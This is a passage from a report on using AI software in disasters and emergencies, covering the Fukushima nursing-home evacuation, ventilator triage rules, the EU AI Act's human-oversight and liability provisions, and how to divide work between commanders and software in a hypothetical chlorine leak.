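The evacuation shortened each resident's life by about 58 days on average. Leaving in March instead of June saved each resident about 13 minutes of life and each member of staff a little over three hours. The shock of the disaster itself may have caused some of the residents' loss, but the researchers estimated from the homes in Soma that it accounts for only 880 of the 11,000 days lost in total.

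Nobody knows how many residents would have died if the homes had waited until June, so the comparison is less one-sided than it looks. The homes were running short of medicines. Matsumoto and colleagues point out that hospitals under orders to shelter had to evacuate because they ran out of staff and supplies. Even with better radiation estimates, the homes would still have needed deliveries of medicine.

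### The dispute over the figures

Experts disagree about how much blame the planners deserve. *Health Impact Caused by a Nuclear Disaster*, a commentary on preparing for future accidents, attributes far more deaths to a "misguided evacuation plan" than to radiation. Matsumoto and colleagues also call the response excessive. Murakami and colleagues decline to criticise the nursing homes, because nobody knew at the time whether the reactors would get worse. Both views can be right, because a decision can be reasonable when it is made and still result from bad planning years earlier.

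The number of deaths is in dispute too. The Reconstruction Agency's *東日本大震災における震災関連死の死者数* (2026), Japan's official count of disaster-related deaths, lists 2,350 in Fukushima Prefecture up to the end of 2025, of whom 2,112 were 66 or older. infoLibre reports that the earthquake and tsunami killed 1,831 people there directly. But "disaster-related" is a legal category for compensation, and it covers people who lost their homes to the tsunami as well as those who fled the radiation. Neighbouring Miyagi Prefecture had no comparable nuclear evacuation but has 932 such deaths, so the 2,350 can't all be due to the nuclear evacuation. The count may also be too low, because bereaved families have to apply.

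The death toll of the Fukushima nuclear accident is politically sensitive. In 2013 Sanae Takaichi, who is now prime minister, said that nobody had died in the accident, and had to apologise. When infoLibre asked the official who monitors health in the prefecture how many people the accident had killed, he replied that this was not his department's responsibility. Even though people rather than machines ran the evacuation, it is still unclear fifteen years later who should answer for its results.

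### What accurate software could have settled

If software had correctly predicted every figure in the table in March 2011, and the homes had had enough supplies to stay, the predictions would have settled whether to evacuate at the doses people actually faced. Staying would have shortened the staff's life expectancy by hours, while evacuating would have shortened the residents' by weeks.

At 100 mSv, staying would take 5,800 days of life in total, against 11,000 for leaving, so software that minimised the total would keep everyone in place. But the staff would bear more than 90% of that loss, an average of 29 days each. A 20-year-old woman on the staff would lose about 49 days. The residents can't stay without her, and she may have children at home. Murakami and colleagues recognise that this is a question of fairness between the two groups. Their total also includes a moral judgement, because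 they chose to count every day of life equally, whatever a person's age or health. They acknowledge that others might disagree with that choice.

Matsumoto and colleagues suggest a simulation to help hospitals decide whether to evacuate or stay. It would predict the health risks to patients and staff from the size of the release, the damage to the building, the available staff and supplies, and the condition of the patients. The SPEEDI forecasts could not do this because they only covered where the release would go. But the factors also include how much radiation exposure is acceptable for patients and staff, which someone has to decide because no instrument can measure it.

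The argument from trust matters more here than the argument from legitimate authority, because nobody forced these homes to evacuate. The staff left partly because they were anxious about the plant, and they might have stayed if someone they trusted had advised them to and medicines had also arrived.

### One ventilator and two patients

When casualties exceed the staff, beds or equipment available, someone has to decide who goes without. Suppose, using invented numbers, that after the chlorine leak the local hospital has one free ventilator and two patients who need it. Perfectly accurate software predicts that a 34-year-old man has a 60% chance of surviving with the ventilator and 30% without it, while an 82-year-old woman has a 50% chance with it and 5% without. If they survive, he can expect to live another 45 years and she can expect another 8.

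| Rule | Comparison (man, woman) | Who gets the ventilator |
|---|---|---|
| Save the most lives | 30 and 45 percentage points gained | the woman |
| Save the most years of life | 0.30 × 45 = 13.5 years and 0.45 × 8 = 3.6 years | the man |
| Treat the patient most likely to survive with treatment | 60% and 50% | the man |
| Treat the patient most likely to die without treatment | 70% and 95% | the woman |
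| Draw lots | equal chances | either |

Better predictions would make the comparisons more reliable, but they can't show which rule to use. This is the clearest case of the first argument, because one patient can gain only if the other loses.

It is less obvious that the doctor at the bedside should choose the rule. The public never gave her authority to put saving more years of life above saving more lives, so the argument from legitimacy favours a rule set by a public body. Matsumoto and colleagues similarly want the government to set criteria for who gets transport and lifesaving care first, and hospitals to train their staff in ethical judgement before a disaster. Muto also warned against placing harsh decisions on frontline responders.

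The doctor would still have to answer to the family of the patient who went without, which under the first rule in the table is the man. She could explain the decision by saying "we give the ventilator to the patient whose chances it improves most, and these were their chances", but not by saying "the computer put him second". She can give the first explanation even if software did the calculation, provided she knows the rule and can check the facts behind the calculation. For example, the software may have overestimated how much the ventilator would help the woman because her record leaves out a serious lung disease.

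### Every case, or only the rule?

Human judgement in a crisis is fallible enough that software could improve on it. SAPEA notes that people under pressure tend to overlook information that doesn't fit their existing view, and staff get many triage decisions wrong even in exercises. People are inconsistent even when they have time, while software would at least give identical cases the same answer. According to Matsumoto and colleagues, the local committees that certify disaster-related deaths in Japan have no uniform standards, so a death may be certified in one town when a similar death is rejected in another.

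A person who follows a rule may not be making a moral choice. From April 2011, Japan ordered evacuation where people would receive an additional 20 mSv or more in a year. Murakami and colleagues trace this figure to limits on radiation exposure at work, which drew on a judgement by Britain's Royal Society about how much risk is acceptable. The moral choice was to apply a limit for workers to children and people in their eighties. An official who compares a reading with 20 mSv is applying those judgements, and nothing of moral value would be lost if software made the comparison instead.

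For cases that the people who wrote a rule foresaw, it may be enough for people to decide the rule, as long as they do so publicly and can change it. Someone who reconsiders each of these cases will sometimes correct an injustice, but she may also favour patients who remind her of her own family.

The Minamisoma homes show why this isn't enough for every case. Japan's criteria for evacuating or sheltering still depend on radiation levels, and Matsumoto and colleagues say there are no detailed standards for a home that is running out of staff or medicine. Software could apply the criteria perfectly and still send patients on a journey that kills them. A nurse who sees that the bus has no oxygen knows something the criteria leave out, and she needs the authority to stop the bus. If she has to record her reason, others can check later whether the case was an exception.

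If people handled only the exceptions, they would face the hardest choices with the least practice, a drawback Bainbridge described. SAPEA calls the resulting loss of skill "moral deskilling". In rationing, though, doctors may have little skill to lose, because few ever have to choose between two patients for one ventilator. They could practise on invented patients like the two above and find out before a disaster how much they disagree.

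## What does the law require of human oversight in emergencies?

The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of software that sorts emergency calls, dispatches crews or prioritizes patients. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2027. The duties don't cover most tools that forecast hazards or map damage, including some that influence evacuations. The Act doesn't settle who is liable when an officer follows bad advice or rejects good advice.

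The Act, passed in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets strict requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. It gives separate duties to the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and the deployer, here the emergency agency that uses it.

### Which emergency tools are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. Point 5(d) covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches police, firefighters or medical aid, sets priorities for dispatching them, or triages emergency patients. The European Emergency Number Association's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* notes that call centres may still use such systems if they meet the Act's conditions.

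The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply this list to examples, including these:

| What the tool does | High-risk? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts emergency calls by urgency and routes responders | Yes | It classifies calls and sets priorities |
| Listens to a call for signs of a life-threatening emergency | Yes | It helps the call handler classify the call |
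| Transcribes a call and picks out keywords | No | It doesn't evaluate or classify the call |
| Predicts how a wildfire will develop and recommends where to send crews | Yes | It influences dispatch directly |
| Models wildfire spread, finds flood-prone areas or monitors earthquakes | No | It has no link to dispatch |
| Interprets weather risks to help commanders position crews in advance | No, by exemption | It prepares a decision that analysts and a commander then make |
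| Shows a commander where casualties are, with readings for radioactivity or toxins | No, by exemption | It organises facts without ranking the casualties |

The exemption covers systems on the list that only do a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The provider has to document why the exemption applies and register the system. The provider can't claim it for a system that profiles people.

Adding a human in the loop does not stop a system from being high-risk. If it did, a vendor could avoid the high-risk duties by adding an approval button. Under the guidelines, human involvement matters only as evidence that the software's own task is minor or preparatory. The cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen would probably be high-risk, even though dispatchers could ignore them.

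Some of the distinctions are slight. A transcription tool that highlights "not breathing" is already selecting which words matter, and a busy call handler may treat the highlight as an alert. The European Commission also does not let a vendor avoid the high-risk category by selling a system as two harmless-looking parts. If a casualty map feeds a program that ranks the casualties, the Commission treats the two as one high-risk system.

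Evacuation tools are a larger gap, because a mistake on an evacuation map could harm far more people than one wrongly sorted call. The guidelines suggest that organisations that carry out evacuations can count as emergency services, so software that decides where to send their teams would probably be high-risk. But the tool in the earlier example, which shades four streets for a duty officer to evacuate, seems to fall outside point 5(d) because it doesn't dispatch anyone.

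SAPEA is inconsistent about whether forecasting tools are high-risk. It says Annex III doesn't cover general early warning, situational awareness or risk prediction unless they directly affect dispatch. But in an example based on the 2021 floods in Germany, it expects a company that supplies early warning and damage assessment to meet the high-risk requirements. The first reading fits point 5(d) and the Commission's draft better.

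According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, though national regulators will probably follow the guidelines. The consultation on the draft closed in July 2026, and the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software.

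### Does Article 14 ban systems with a human out of the loop?

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a web page with the text and a non-binding summary, explains that people must be able to monitor, interpret and override the system, and must be aware that they might rely on it too much. The oversight should suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where it is used.

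The Act's wording allows a system to act without prior human approval, provided people can oversee it effectively. For example, a dispatch system could send the nearest ambulance at once while a dispatcher watches and can recall it, which is called having a human on the loop. This oversight is effective if the dispatcher can follow what the system is doing and step in quickly enough. SAPEA reads the requirement more strictly and lists the lack of a consistent human in the loop as a gap between crisis tools and what the Act requires.

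The Act's rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, supports this reading. It requires at least two competent people to verify critical decisions, with some exceptions for police and border control. The legislators did not write a similar rule for ambulances.

A system with a human out of the loop is harder to reconcile with Article 14, because software that nobody can monitor or override would fail the design requirement. If the software has a monitoring screen and an override but the agency assigns nobody to use them, the provider may have met its duty while the agency has failed in its own. Article 14 allows a high-risk system to act before a person approves, but the Act as a whole leaves little room to run one without supervision. Earthquake alerts that go out in seconds are mostly unaffected, because general monitoring of earthquakes isn't on the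 high-risk list.

If the evacuation map with four shaded streets did count as high-risk, the officer's approvals would be poor evidence of effective oversight. She can't see what the shading is based on, so she can't properly interpret the map or judge when to override it.

The Act doesn't specify how well people must perform for their oversight to count as effective. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm from the system less likely and less severe. They argue that an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to act on it. By their standard, a call handler whose review causes serious errors more often than it prevents them is not overseeing the system effectively, even if she reads each recommendation carefully.

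Gaube and colleagues also point out that oversight doesn't have to happen in real time. A reviewer can go through a month of dispatch records, find that the software keeps underrating calls from one district, and have it retrained. That wouldn't help a patient whose ambulance is late tonight, but it can catch a pattern that no call handler would see from single calls. Their framework is a research proposal with no legal force. Regulators and courts will still need some way to test whether oversight is effective, and the experiments on how often reviewers miss errors suggest that they shouldn't accept a person's presence as proof.

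### What the agency has to do

The law places much of the responsibility on providers, who must ensure that high-risk systems have risk management, good training data, documentation, logs and protection against cyberattack. The systems normally have to pass a conformity assessment before they go on sale. SAPEA found at the end of 2025 that many tools in use or on trial in crisis management did not fully meet these standards. The training data was often incomplete or biased, the documentation was often informal, and most tools had no conformity assessment. Some of SAPEA's examples, such as software that assesses damage from satellite images, may never need an assessment if they stay off the high-risk list.

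Article 26 requires the agency itself to follow the provider's instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For a small agency, this may be the most demanding part of the Act. If one officer watches the dispatch software for a whole county at night, has never practised without it and has nobody to call, the agency will struggle to show she has the support she needs. The same is true if her superiors expect her to accept whatever the software recommends.

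Before using a high-risk AI system, public agencies in the European Union must also assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. They can now refer to their data protection assessment where the two overlap.

A lighter training duty already applies to every AI system, high-risk or not. Under the 2026 amendment, providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that this understanding is sufficient. An agency could probably satisfy this duty with a short course, which would be a modest safeguard for the forecasting and evacuation tools that Article 14 does not cover.

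An agency can take on a provider's duties by accident. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider. An LLM that drafts situation reports is not high-risk, but if a control room sets up the same LLM to rank incoming calls, it may have to meet the requirements for data, documentation and testing. The LLM's developer may also have ruled out such uses in its terms.

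Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older safeguard, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated processing of their personal data if the effects on them are significant, with some exceptions. SAPEA considers this right relevant to software that allocates aid, and thinks people should be able to ask for a human review where feasible. The right is less useful against a bad evacuation map, which may draw on weather data and street plans without any decision about a particular person. The GDPR allows responders to use personal data to save lives, but the use has to be necessary and proportionate.

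### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties start on two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses in Annex III, such as sorting emergency calls.
- 2 August 2028 for AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products, or is itself such a product. Triage software that counts as a medical device can fall into this group.

The European Union attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national regulators. Each member state must also have at least one regulatory sandbox running by 2 August 2027, where developers can test AI under official supervision before selling it. SAPEA had suggested sandboxes for disaster management because agencies otherwise have to choose between an untested tool and no tool.

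Systems already on the market get more time. A company that first sells a dispatch system in November 2027 can keep selling the same model to other cities in 2028 and 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A competitor that launches in January 2028 must comply from the first sale. If a system is intended for public authorities, the company and the agencies that use it must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A system intended only for private hospitals has no such deadline.

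This arrangement spares agencies from replacing working software overnight. It also gives a company a reason to delay a major redesign, even one that would make the software easier to supervise, because the full requirements would then apply sooner. An agency that buys dispatch software in 2028 should therefore ask when the model first went on sale, and could write an Article 14 standard of oversight into the contract.

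### Chemical attacks and national security

The Act doesn't apply to AI that member states use only for military, defence or national security purposes. SAPEA warns that this exemption could cover some CBRN responses, especially after a terrorist attack. Civil protection stays within the Act unless it clearly operates under a national security mandate.

The boundary might shift in the chlorine leak, depending on why the train derailed. If a broken rail caused the derailment, the leak is an accident, and the Act covers the fire and ambulance services' software. If investigators find that somebody sabotaged the track, the army may bring its own triage and hazard-mapping systems. The Act would not require human oversight of those systems, although the gas and the patients are the same. It should still cover the ambulance service's triage software, because the service also uses it for ordinary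 accidents.

The exemption would mainly remove protection from triage and dispatch systems. It matters less for hazard maps, because a dispersion model with no link to dispatch would probably not be high-risk even after an accident, and a commander's display of toxin readings would be exempt if it didn't rank casualties. An agency that expects to work beside the military can avoid having two standards in the same emergency by agreeing beforehand that a person will supervise both its own systems and the military's.

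### Legal permission to act on advice

Officials may also need legal permission to rely on software. Sujit Mohanty, who heads a branch of the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, argued this at a summit in India in February 2026, according to Business Standard's *AI usage in disaster management needs legal framework*. He gave the example of a district magistrate who has to decide when to evacuate, how many people to move and where to send them. Mohanty said the magistrate can't act on just any app without legal backing and supporting policies, and that apps lacking these would "sit there as dashboards".

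He did not describe what such a law should contain, and the report gives no case in which an official ignored a good forecast because there was no such law. But he describes a different problem from the one the AI Act addresses. The Act sets conditions for the software. It doesn't establish whether a 60% chance of flooding is enough for a mayor to close a road, or protect her if the road then stays dry.

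American local officials have even less legal guidance. According to SAPEA, the AI Act applies to American companies when agencies use their systems in the EU, but it doesn't cover a Texas county that uses the same product. White House rules on government AI apply to federal agencies, not to the counties and cities that manage most emergencies. Local officials depend on state law, their own policies and whatever terms they can negotiate with the vendor.

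### Who is liable when the advice is wrong

Regulators can fine companies that break the AI Act, but the Act has no rules on compensating people who are hurt. They have to rely on other laws, which differ between countries. The officer who made the decision, the agency that employs her and the company that made the software could be liable.

In negligence cases, courts generally ask whether someone acted reasonably on what they knew at the time. By that test, the officer who approved the four-street map before the gas reached a fifth street was probably not negligent, unless she ignored a crew's warning from that street. The agency's conduct also matters, because it may have chosen an unsuitable tool or failed to train her.

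A decision to reject good advice may look worse afterwards than it was. Suppose the software recommended evacuating five streets, and the officer left out the fifth because a crew there reported clean air. Then the wind changed and the air there became unsafe. Her decision may have been reasonable, but the log now shows that she overruled correct advice. An officer who expects to be judged by that log has a reason to follow advice she doubts, which would defeat the purpose of the override. A short record of why she rejected the advice would help a court judge her decision on what she knew at the time.

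An EU directive from 2024 treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation from the company for a defect without proving negligence. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. A hazard map that doesn't show the age of its wind reading might count as defective, but that is harder to argue if the map shows the age and the officer ignores it. The Commission also proposed a directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025, so national law still governs fault-based claims.

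SAPEA thinks that emergency services may avoid AI tools that lack clear approval or standards because they fear the legal consequences if a tool fails. It points to Italy's 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed more than 300 people. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a civil protection official of manslaughter over reassurances given to residents beforehand. An appeal court acquitted the scientists two years later and reduced the official's sentence. The case did not involve AI, but it shows that people who interpret an uncertain forecast can face years of criminal proceedings even if they are eventually cleared.

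SAPEA proposes separating the forecast from the rule for acting on it. An authority would set the rule before any emergency, for example that it evacuates a street when the chance of dangerous gas there exceeds 10%, whether the estimate comes from AI or a chemist. An officer who applied the rule could then show that she had not invented the threshold during the emergency, and Mohanty's magistrate would have legal backing. The officer would still need permission to depart from the rule when she can see that it doesn't fit.

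Even with such a rule, it would be unclear how much protection an officer gets from following a system that has passed its conformity assessment, or whether an agency could be negligent for not using a tool that its neighbours have. The second question will matter more if the tools improve, because a family could then argue that software would have found the fifth street in time.

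## How should the work be divided so that oversight holds under pressure?

European law requires effective oversight of some AI systems used in emergencies but leaves agencies to work out how to provide it. A sensible starting point is to let software raise alarms, calculate and draft without waiting for anyone, while people decide whether to take actions that could do serious harm and when the danger is over. The right division varies by decision, even within a single incident, as the chlorine leak shows.

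### The chlorine leak, minute by minute

The times in the table are invented and are measured from the first emergency call. The town is assumed to have call-sorting software, a dispersion model and a few gas monitors.

| Minutes after first call | Decision | What the machine does | Who decides | Time available | If the system fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Alarm | Links the calls to the derailed train and its cargo list, and raises the alarm | Software or the call handler can raise it, but only a person can cancel it | 1 minute | The call handler uses a printed card: several callers who smell bleach mean a chemical incident |
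| 2–3 | Hospital notice | Sends a first notice automatically | Nobody approves the first notice; the emergency operations centre decides what to add | Seconds | The operations centre phones the hospital |
| 10–11 | First isolation distance | Shows the guidebook distances for a small leak and a large one | Incident commander | 1 minute | She uses the printed guidebook in the fire engine |
| 11–16 | Shelter or evacuate | Runs the dispersion model for many winds and leak rates, and lists places such as the care home | The warning authority's duty officer, with the commander's advice | 5 minutes | The officer uses a default agreed beforehand, such as sheltering |
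| 16–18 | Public message | Fills in a prepared message, translates it and sends it after the officer approves | The same duty officer | 2 minutes | Radio stations read out the prepared message and police use loudspeakers |
| 25–35 | Responder entry | Tracks gas readings, air supplies and the crew's position | Incident commander, with a hazardous-materials specialist | 10 minutes, or less for a rescue | The crew relies on handheld monitors and a clock, and leaves if it loses radio contact |
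| Hours to days | All-clear | Maps the readings and marks places that nobody has measured | The agencies' joint command, with public health specialists | Hours | The area stays closed until specialists finish the work by hand |

The first hospital notice needs no approval because a false one does little harm. Staff prepare some beds and then stand down. A person should add details later because some are easy to overlook. The UK Health Security Agency's guidance, *Chlorine Incident management*, warns that fluid on the lungs can take up to 36 hours to develop, so the hospital shouldn't assume that a patient who feels better by morning is out of danger.

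The first isolation distance depends on how much is leaking, which the commander can't see. *UN/NA 1017*, a chlorine datasheet from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, reproduces the distances in the 2024 American guidebook for transport accidents. Crews should keep everyone 200 feet (60 metres) from a small leak but 3,000 feet (about 900 metres) from a large leak from a rail tank car. Software can display both distances at once. If the commander can't tell which applies, she should start with the larger and reduce it later.

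The choice between shelter and evacuation depends on time as well as concentration. Chlorine can threaten life at 20 parts per million (ppm) over one hour, or at 10 ppm over four, according to the American exposure levels that UKHSA lists. The care home monitor in the earlier example read 12 ppm, which is below the life-threatening level for one hour of exposure but above it for four. Indoor air starts cleaner, but gas seeps in. The duty officer therefore needs to know how soon crews can stop the leak, which the commander can estimate better than a dispersion model can.

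A standard public message may also be wrong for some of the people who receive it. UKHSA advises people to close doors and windows, stop ventilation and preferably stay in upstairs rooms that face away from the leak. Going upstairs makes sense for a gas that collects in low ground, but some care home residents can't climb stairs, so somebody has to phone the home.

Sources differ on what protection responders need before they go in. For liquefied chlorine, UKHSA lists a gas-tight suit with breathing apparatus. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Planning and Decision Framework for Chemical Incident Consequence Management* (2022) describes a crew that entered the danger area in "Level B" protection, which includes breathing apparatus but not a gas-tight suit. An LLM that combined American and British guidance could easily leave out this difference, so the commander should see where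 its advice comes from.

### Agree the triggers beforehand

A trigger is a condition that starts an action, as in "if a rail tank car leaks chlorine, clear everyone within 900 metres". It lets the commander act without waiting for a source term (an estimate of how much material is being released), which may never come. Officials at Fukushima had forecasts of the plume's direction but no agreed rule for using them.

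The guidebook distances are triggers of this kind. Specialists worked them out long before any particular crew needed them, and Argonne National Laboratory's *Development of the Table of Initial Isolation and Protective Action Distances* documents that work. Crews use the guidebook in real incidents, so there is more practical experience with this measure than with most. That experience shows that crews can apply the distances quickly, but it does not show that the distances save more lives than a good commander's own judgement.

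A theoretical FEMA scenario of a chlorine release shows how officials use triggers and depart from them. It draws on a real release, in which about 40 tons of chlorine escaped from a derailed tank car early in the morning. Local officials first evacuated everyone within half a mile (800 metres) and told people further out to shelter. They then extended the evacuation to one mile because of the wind, readings a crew had taken near the wreck, and doubts about the other tank cars.

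The guidebook used in that case recommended protecting people up to 1.5 miles downwind by day and 4.6 miles (7.4 kilometres) by night. Officials chose 2 miles. Modelling and air monitoring later narrowed the area of concern to 600 yards (about 550 metres), but some of the gas had dispersed by then, so this doesn't show the guidebook distance was too cautious.

It is unclear what officials told people within 2 miles of the wreck to do. In FEMA's narrative, people between 1 and 2 miles away sheltered, but in its table, everyone within 2 miles evacuated. An agency that lets officials depart from a trigger should at least log what they decided and why.

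Triggers also have limits that software can hide. NOAA notes that the distances apply to transport accidents, not to spills at facilities. A program that recognised only the word "chlorine" might apply these distances to a leak at a waterworks. For a large leak from a rail tank car at night in light wind, the current guidebook recommends protecting people for more than 7 miles (11 kilometres) downwind. In the example the wind is shifting, so different streets may soon be downwind.

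Guides also give different distances for different purposes. The general precaution in NOAA's *Chemical Datasheet* is to isolate any leak by at least 100 metres, while UKHSA advises moving non-essential staff at least 250 metres away. A tool that displays 60, 100, 250 and 900 metres side by side does not help the commander. The agency has to choose its guide beforehand and show her only the distances from that guide.

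### Let the machine raise the alarm but not declare safety

A false alarm usually does less harm than a false all-clear, which can send a family home to a house full of gas. The machine can therefore raise an alarm on weak evidence, but the absence of an alarm shouldn't count as permission to return.

Silence means little if the monitor is in the wrong place. Suppose there is an even chance that chlorine remains in a hollow beside the care home. A monitor in the hollow would detect it 95% of the time, while one on the road above would detect it only 30% of the time. If neither gives false alarms, the chance that gas remains after a monitor detects nothing is

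*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

where *p* is the chance of gas before the reading and *d* is the chance that the monitor would detect it. With the monitor in the hollow, the chance falls from 50% to about 5%. With the one on the road, it falls only to 41%, although both screens show the same zero. In FEMA's example, eight of the nine people who died were on ground lower than the crash.

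Before letting people return, the officials in that example monitored the air, wiped surfaces to test for acid, sampled schools and businesses, and offered to sample homes. In the days after the release, any reading above 0.1 ppm required action. The highest was 3.7 ppm, which exceeds the 2.8 ppm at which ten minutes' exposure can cause lasting harm. The joint command gave the all-clear using criteria it had agreed with specialists. This is established practice, but nobody compared it with an automatic all-clear.

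If software can only raise alarms, false ones will pile up, and staff may start to ignore them. In the Copenhagen trial, about four in five alerts were false. A person therefore needs a quick way to cancel an alarm, and the software can help by listing the readings that suggest it is false.

### Record the commander's view first

A commander who sees the software's suggestion before she has formed a view may lean towards it because of anchoring or automation bias. One remedy is for her to state her own plan before the software shows its advice. She might radio, "Cordon at 500 metres, wind from the west, keep people indoors." This takes about ten seconds and suits experienced commanders, who usually have a first idea quickly.

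If the software then suggests 200 metres, she and the operations centre can both see the difference and ask what explains it. The software may have assumed a smaller hole, or she may have missed a change in the wind. If she has no view, she can say so. The operations centre then knows that she can't check the advice, and it can find a specialist who can.

The evidence for having commanders commit to an answer aloud before they see the AI's is indirect. In the study by Xu and colleagues, participants tended to settle on the first suggestion they saw. In the Google DeepMind study, raters did best when they saw the evidence without the AI's verdict. Neither study tested this measure, and neither involved commanders. Committing aloud could also make a commander defend a bad first idea, so an agency should try the measure in exercises before making it a rule.

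### Show uncertainty that someone can act on

A hazard map with a single sharp boundary suggests that people just outside that boundary are safe. SAPEA considers calibrated confidence essential where a person has to approve the AI's advice, because it helps them recognise when the AI is operating outside the conditions it was trained on.

However, showing a confidence score as a percentage may not help, because such scores made wrong advice more convincing in at least one experiment. Gaube and colleagues also caution that explanations and transparency don't guarantee that people will understand a system or intervene reliably.

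Showing the duty officer what would change the decision is probably more useful than showing her "confidence: 82%". The map could use one colour for streets that the gas reaches in nearly every run of the model and another for streets that it reaches in only a few. Beside it, the screen could show "wind reading: airport, 20 km away, 40 minutes old", which she can check with the crew at the scene.

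This design follows from how earlier errors happened. It still needs a test of whether officers who use it catch more wrong maps, and whether they also reject more correct ones.

### Name an overseer who has time and authority

Gaube and colleagues analysed the oversight of a hiring system as a paper exercise. The organisation had formally appointed two overseers, but their roles were so unclear that neither might take responsibility.

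In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) describe four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's marking of student tests without a clear method. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check everything, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses, and they wanted a clear description of their role.

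Faas and colleagues draw on earlier research that sets four conditions for an effective overseer. Applied to the duty officer in the chlorine leak, they mean that:

- she can stop or change the evacuation message
- she knows enough to recognise a bad map
- she is in a fit state to judge it, which is doubtful in the eleventh hour of a night shift
- she wants to do the job properly.

The last condition depends partly on her employer. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly. A dispatch centre that ranks staff by how fast they clear the screen gives them that incentive.

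The evidence comes from marking tests and describes how people experienced the work, not how many errors they caught. In a small agency, the duty officer handling the chlorine leak can't phone the care home, approve the message and check the model at the same time. Either a second person has to check the model, perhaps a specialist on call in a neighbouring region, or the agency should admit that nobody is overseeing it.

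### Practise with the system switched off

Drills without the software keep up the skills that people lose when it does the routine work. They also show whether the fallbacks in the table exist, for example whether the printed guidebook is still in the fire engine.

An agency that practises only with the software switched off from the start will be unprepared for two harder kinds of failure. In that drill, everyone knows that the system has failed. If it fails halfway through, staff also have to find out where the crews are and what the software had already sent. The hardest drill leaves the software running with a frozen wind reading, so the map still looks normal but becomes increasingly wrong.

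According to SAPEA, practitioners value simulations for practising judgement under stress, particularly for firefighters. The case for switching the AI off in drills rests mainly on Bainbridge's argument about lost skills and on the certainty that connections fail in disasters. Neither shows how often staff need to practise. An agency can find out by repeating the same drill after three, six and twelve months and recording when performance starts to fall.

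### Four proposals for the whole system

Each of these measures deals with one weakness. Several researchers and practitioners have proposed ways to design the whole arrangement of people and machines.

Gaube and colleagues' 2026 framework, developed from discussions at a research seminar, separates a task from its oversight. In the chlorine leak, the task is to protect the town, which involves the commander, the duty officer and the dispersion model, among others. Oversight means noticing when the software puts that task at risk and responding. One person can do both, as the duty officer does when she uses a map and also questions it.

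Oversight is a loop in which the overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides and intervenes, and then watches the effect. Monitoring can fail because information is missing, the overseer doesn't notice it, or she misreads it. If an old wind reading doesn't appear on the screen, training her to be more alert won't help. If she overlooks the reading because it's in small grey type, the screen needs a new design. If she sees it but doesn't realise that it matters, she needs training.

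The framework also divides oversight among people who work on different timescales. The duty officer corrects tonight's map. An analyst compares a year of maps with what happened and asks the developer to fix recurring errors. A compliance officer checks that the agency is meeting its legal and contractual duties. When the duty officer finds a problem she can't fix, she needs a way to report it to the analyst.

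The researchers turned the framework into a template and completed it for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The template helped them find unclear responsibilities, but they didn't test it in practice or measure whether overseers who used it caught more errors. None of the four cases was in emergency management.

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods set out the idea of a joint cognitive system in 1983. It treats people and machines as one system, so designers ask how well the whole system does the job. *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, by Justin Kates and Emily Martuscello in Domestic Preparedness, applies this idea to an imagined flood. An AI forecast alerts residents' phones and a navigation app steers them around flooded roads before officials have issued a warning. People leave while the emergency managers are still meeting, and officials then struggle to check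 the routes and match their own messages to the app's. In the better version of the scenario, the managers validate the forecast, adjust the routes and give out one consistent message.

The story illustrates an argument without testing it, and it could support the opposite conclusion. The Texas floods show that people may die while officials are still getting organised, so the early departures might save lives. The stronger point is that officials should know in advance what the app will tell people. Kates and Martuscello also want staff to remain able to work by hand.

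The idea of a hybrid emergency operations centre comes from Min's literature review of nuclear emergency planning, *Advanced Modeling and Management Strategies for Nuclear and Radiological Incidents*, and not from a trial. Min finds that current tools rely heavily on predefined scenarios and on following procedure, and give little help with exploring alternatives as an emergency changes. A hybrid centre would connect the models to the staff's daily procedures and to decision-makers. In the chlorine leak, the duty officer could ask what happens if the wind turns at four o'clock, and the answer would reach the people arranging buses as well as the specialist who runs the model.

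SAPEA gives the ORCHID project as an early example of a hybrid system, in which people and AI work as a team. It considers the older approach, which dates from 1951 and relied on lists of what people and machines each do better, too static for a crisis. A hybrid team needs a shared picture of the situation, and people have to be able to see what the machine is doing and redirect it. The division of work also has to change as conditions do. For example, software might assign search areas to drones until a crew hears someone shouting, and then a person takes over two of the drones.

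SAPEA refers to ORCHID in connection with its case studies, including one on disaster response in Nepal. A case study can show that people were able to use a system in a disaster, but an agency needs its own measurements to learn how they would have done without it.

### What an agency can measure

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three standards of effective oversight, each harder to meet than the last: people can take over when the system fails, they can detect its errors, and they and the system together can do better than either alone. An agency can test all three with four measures.

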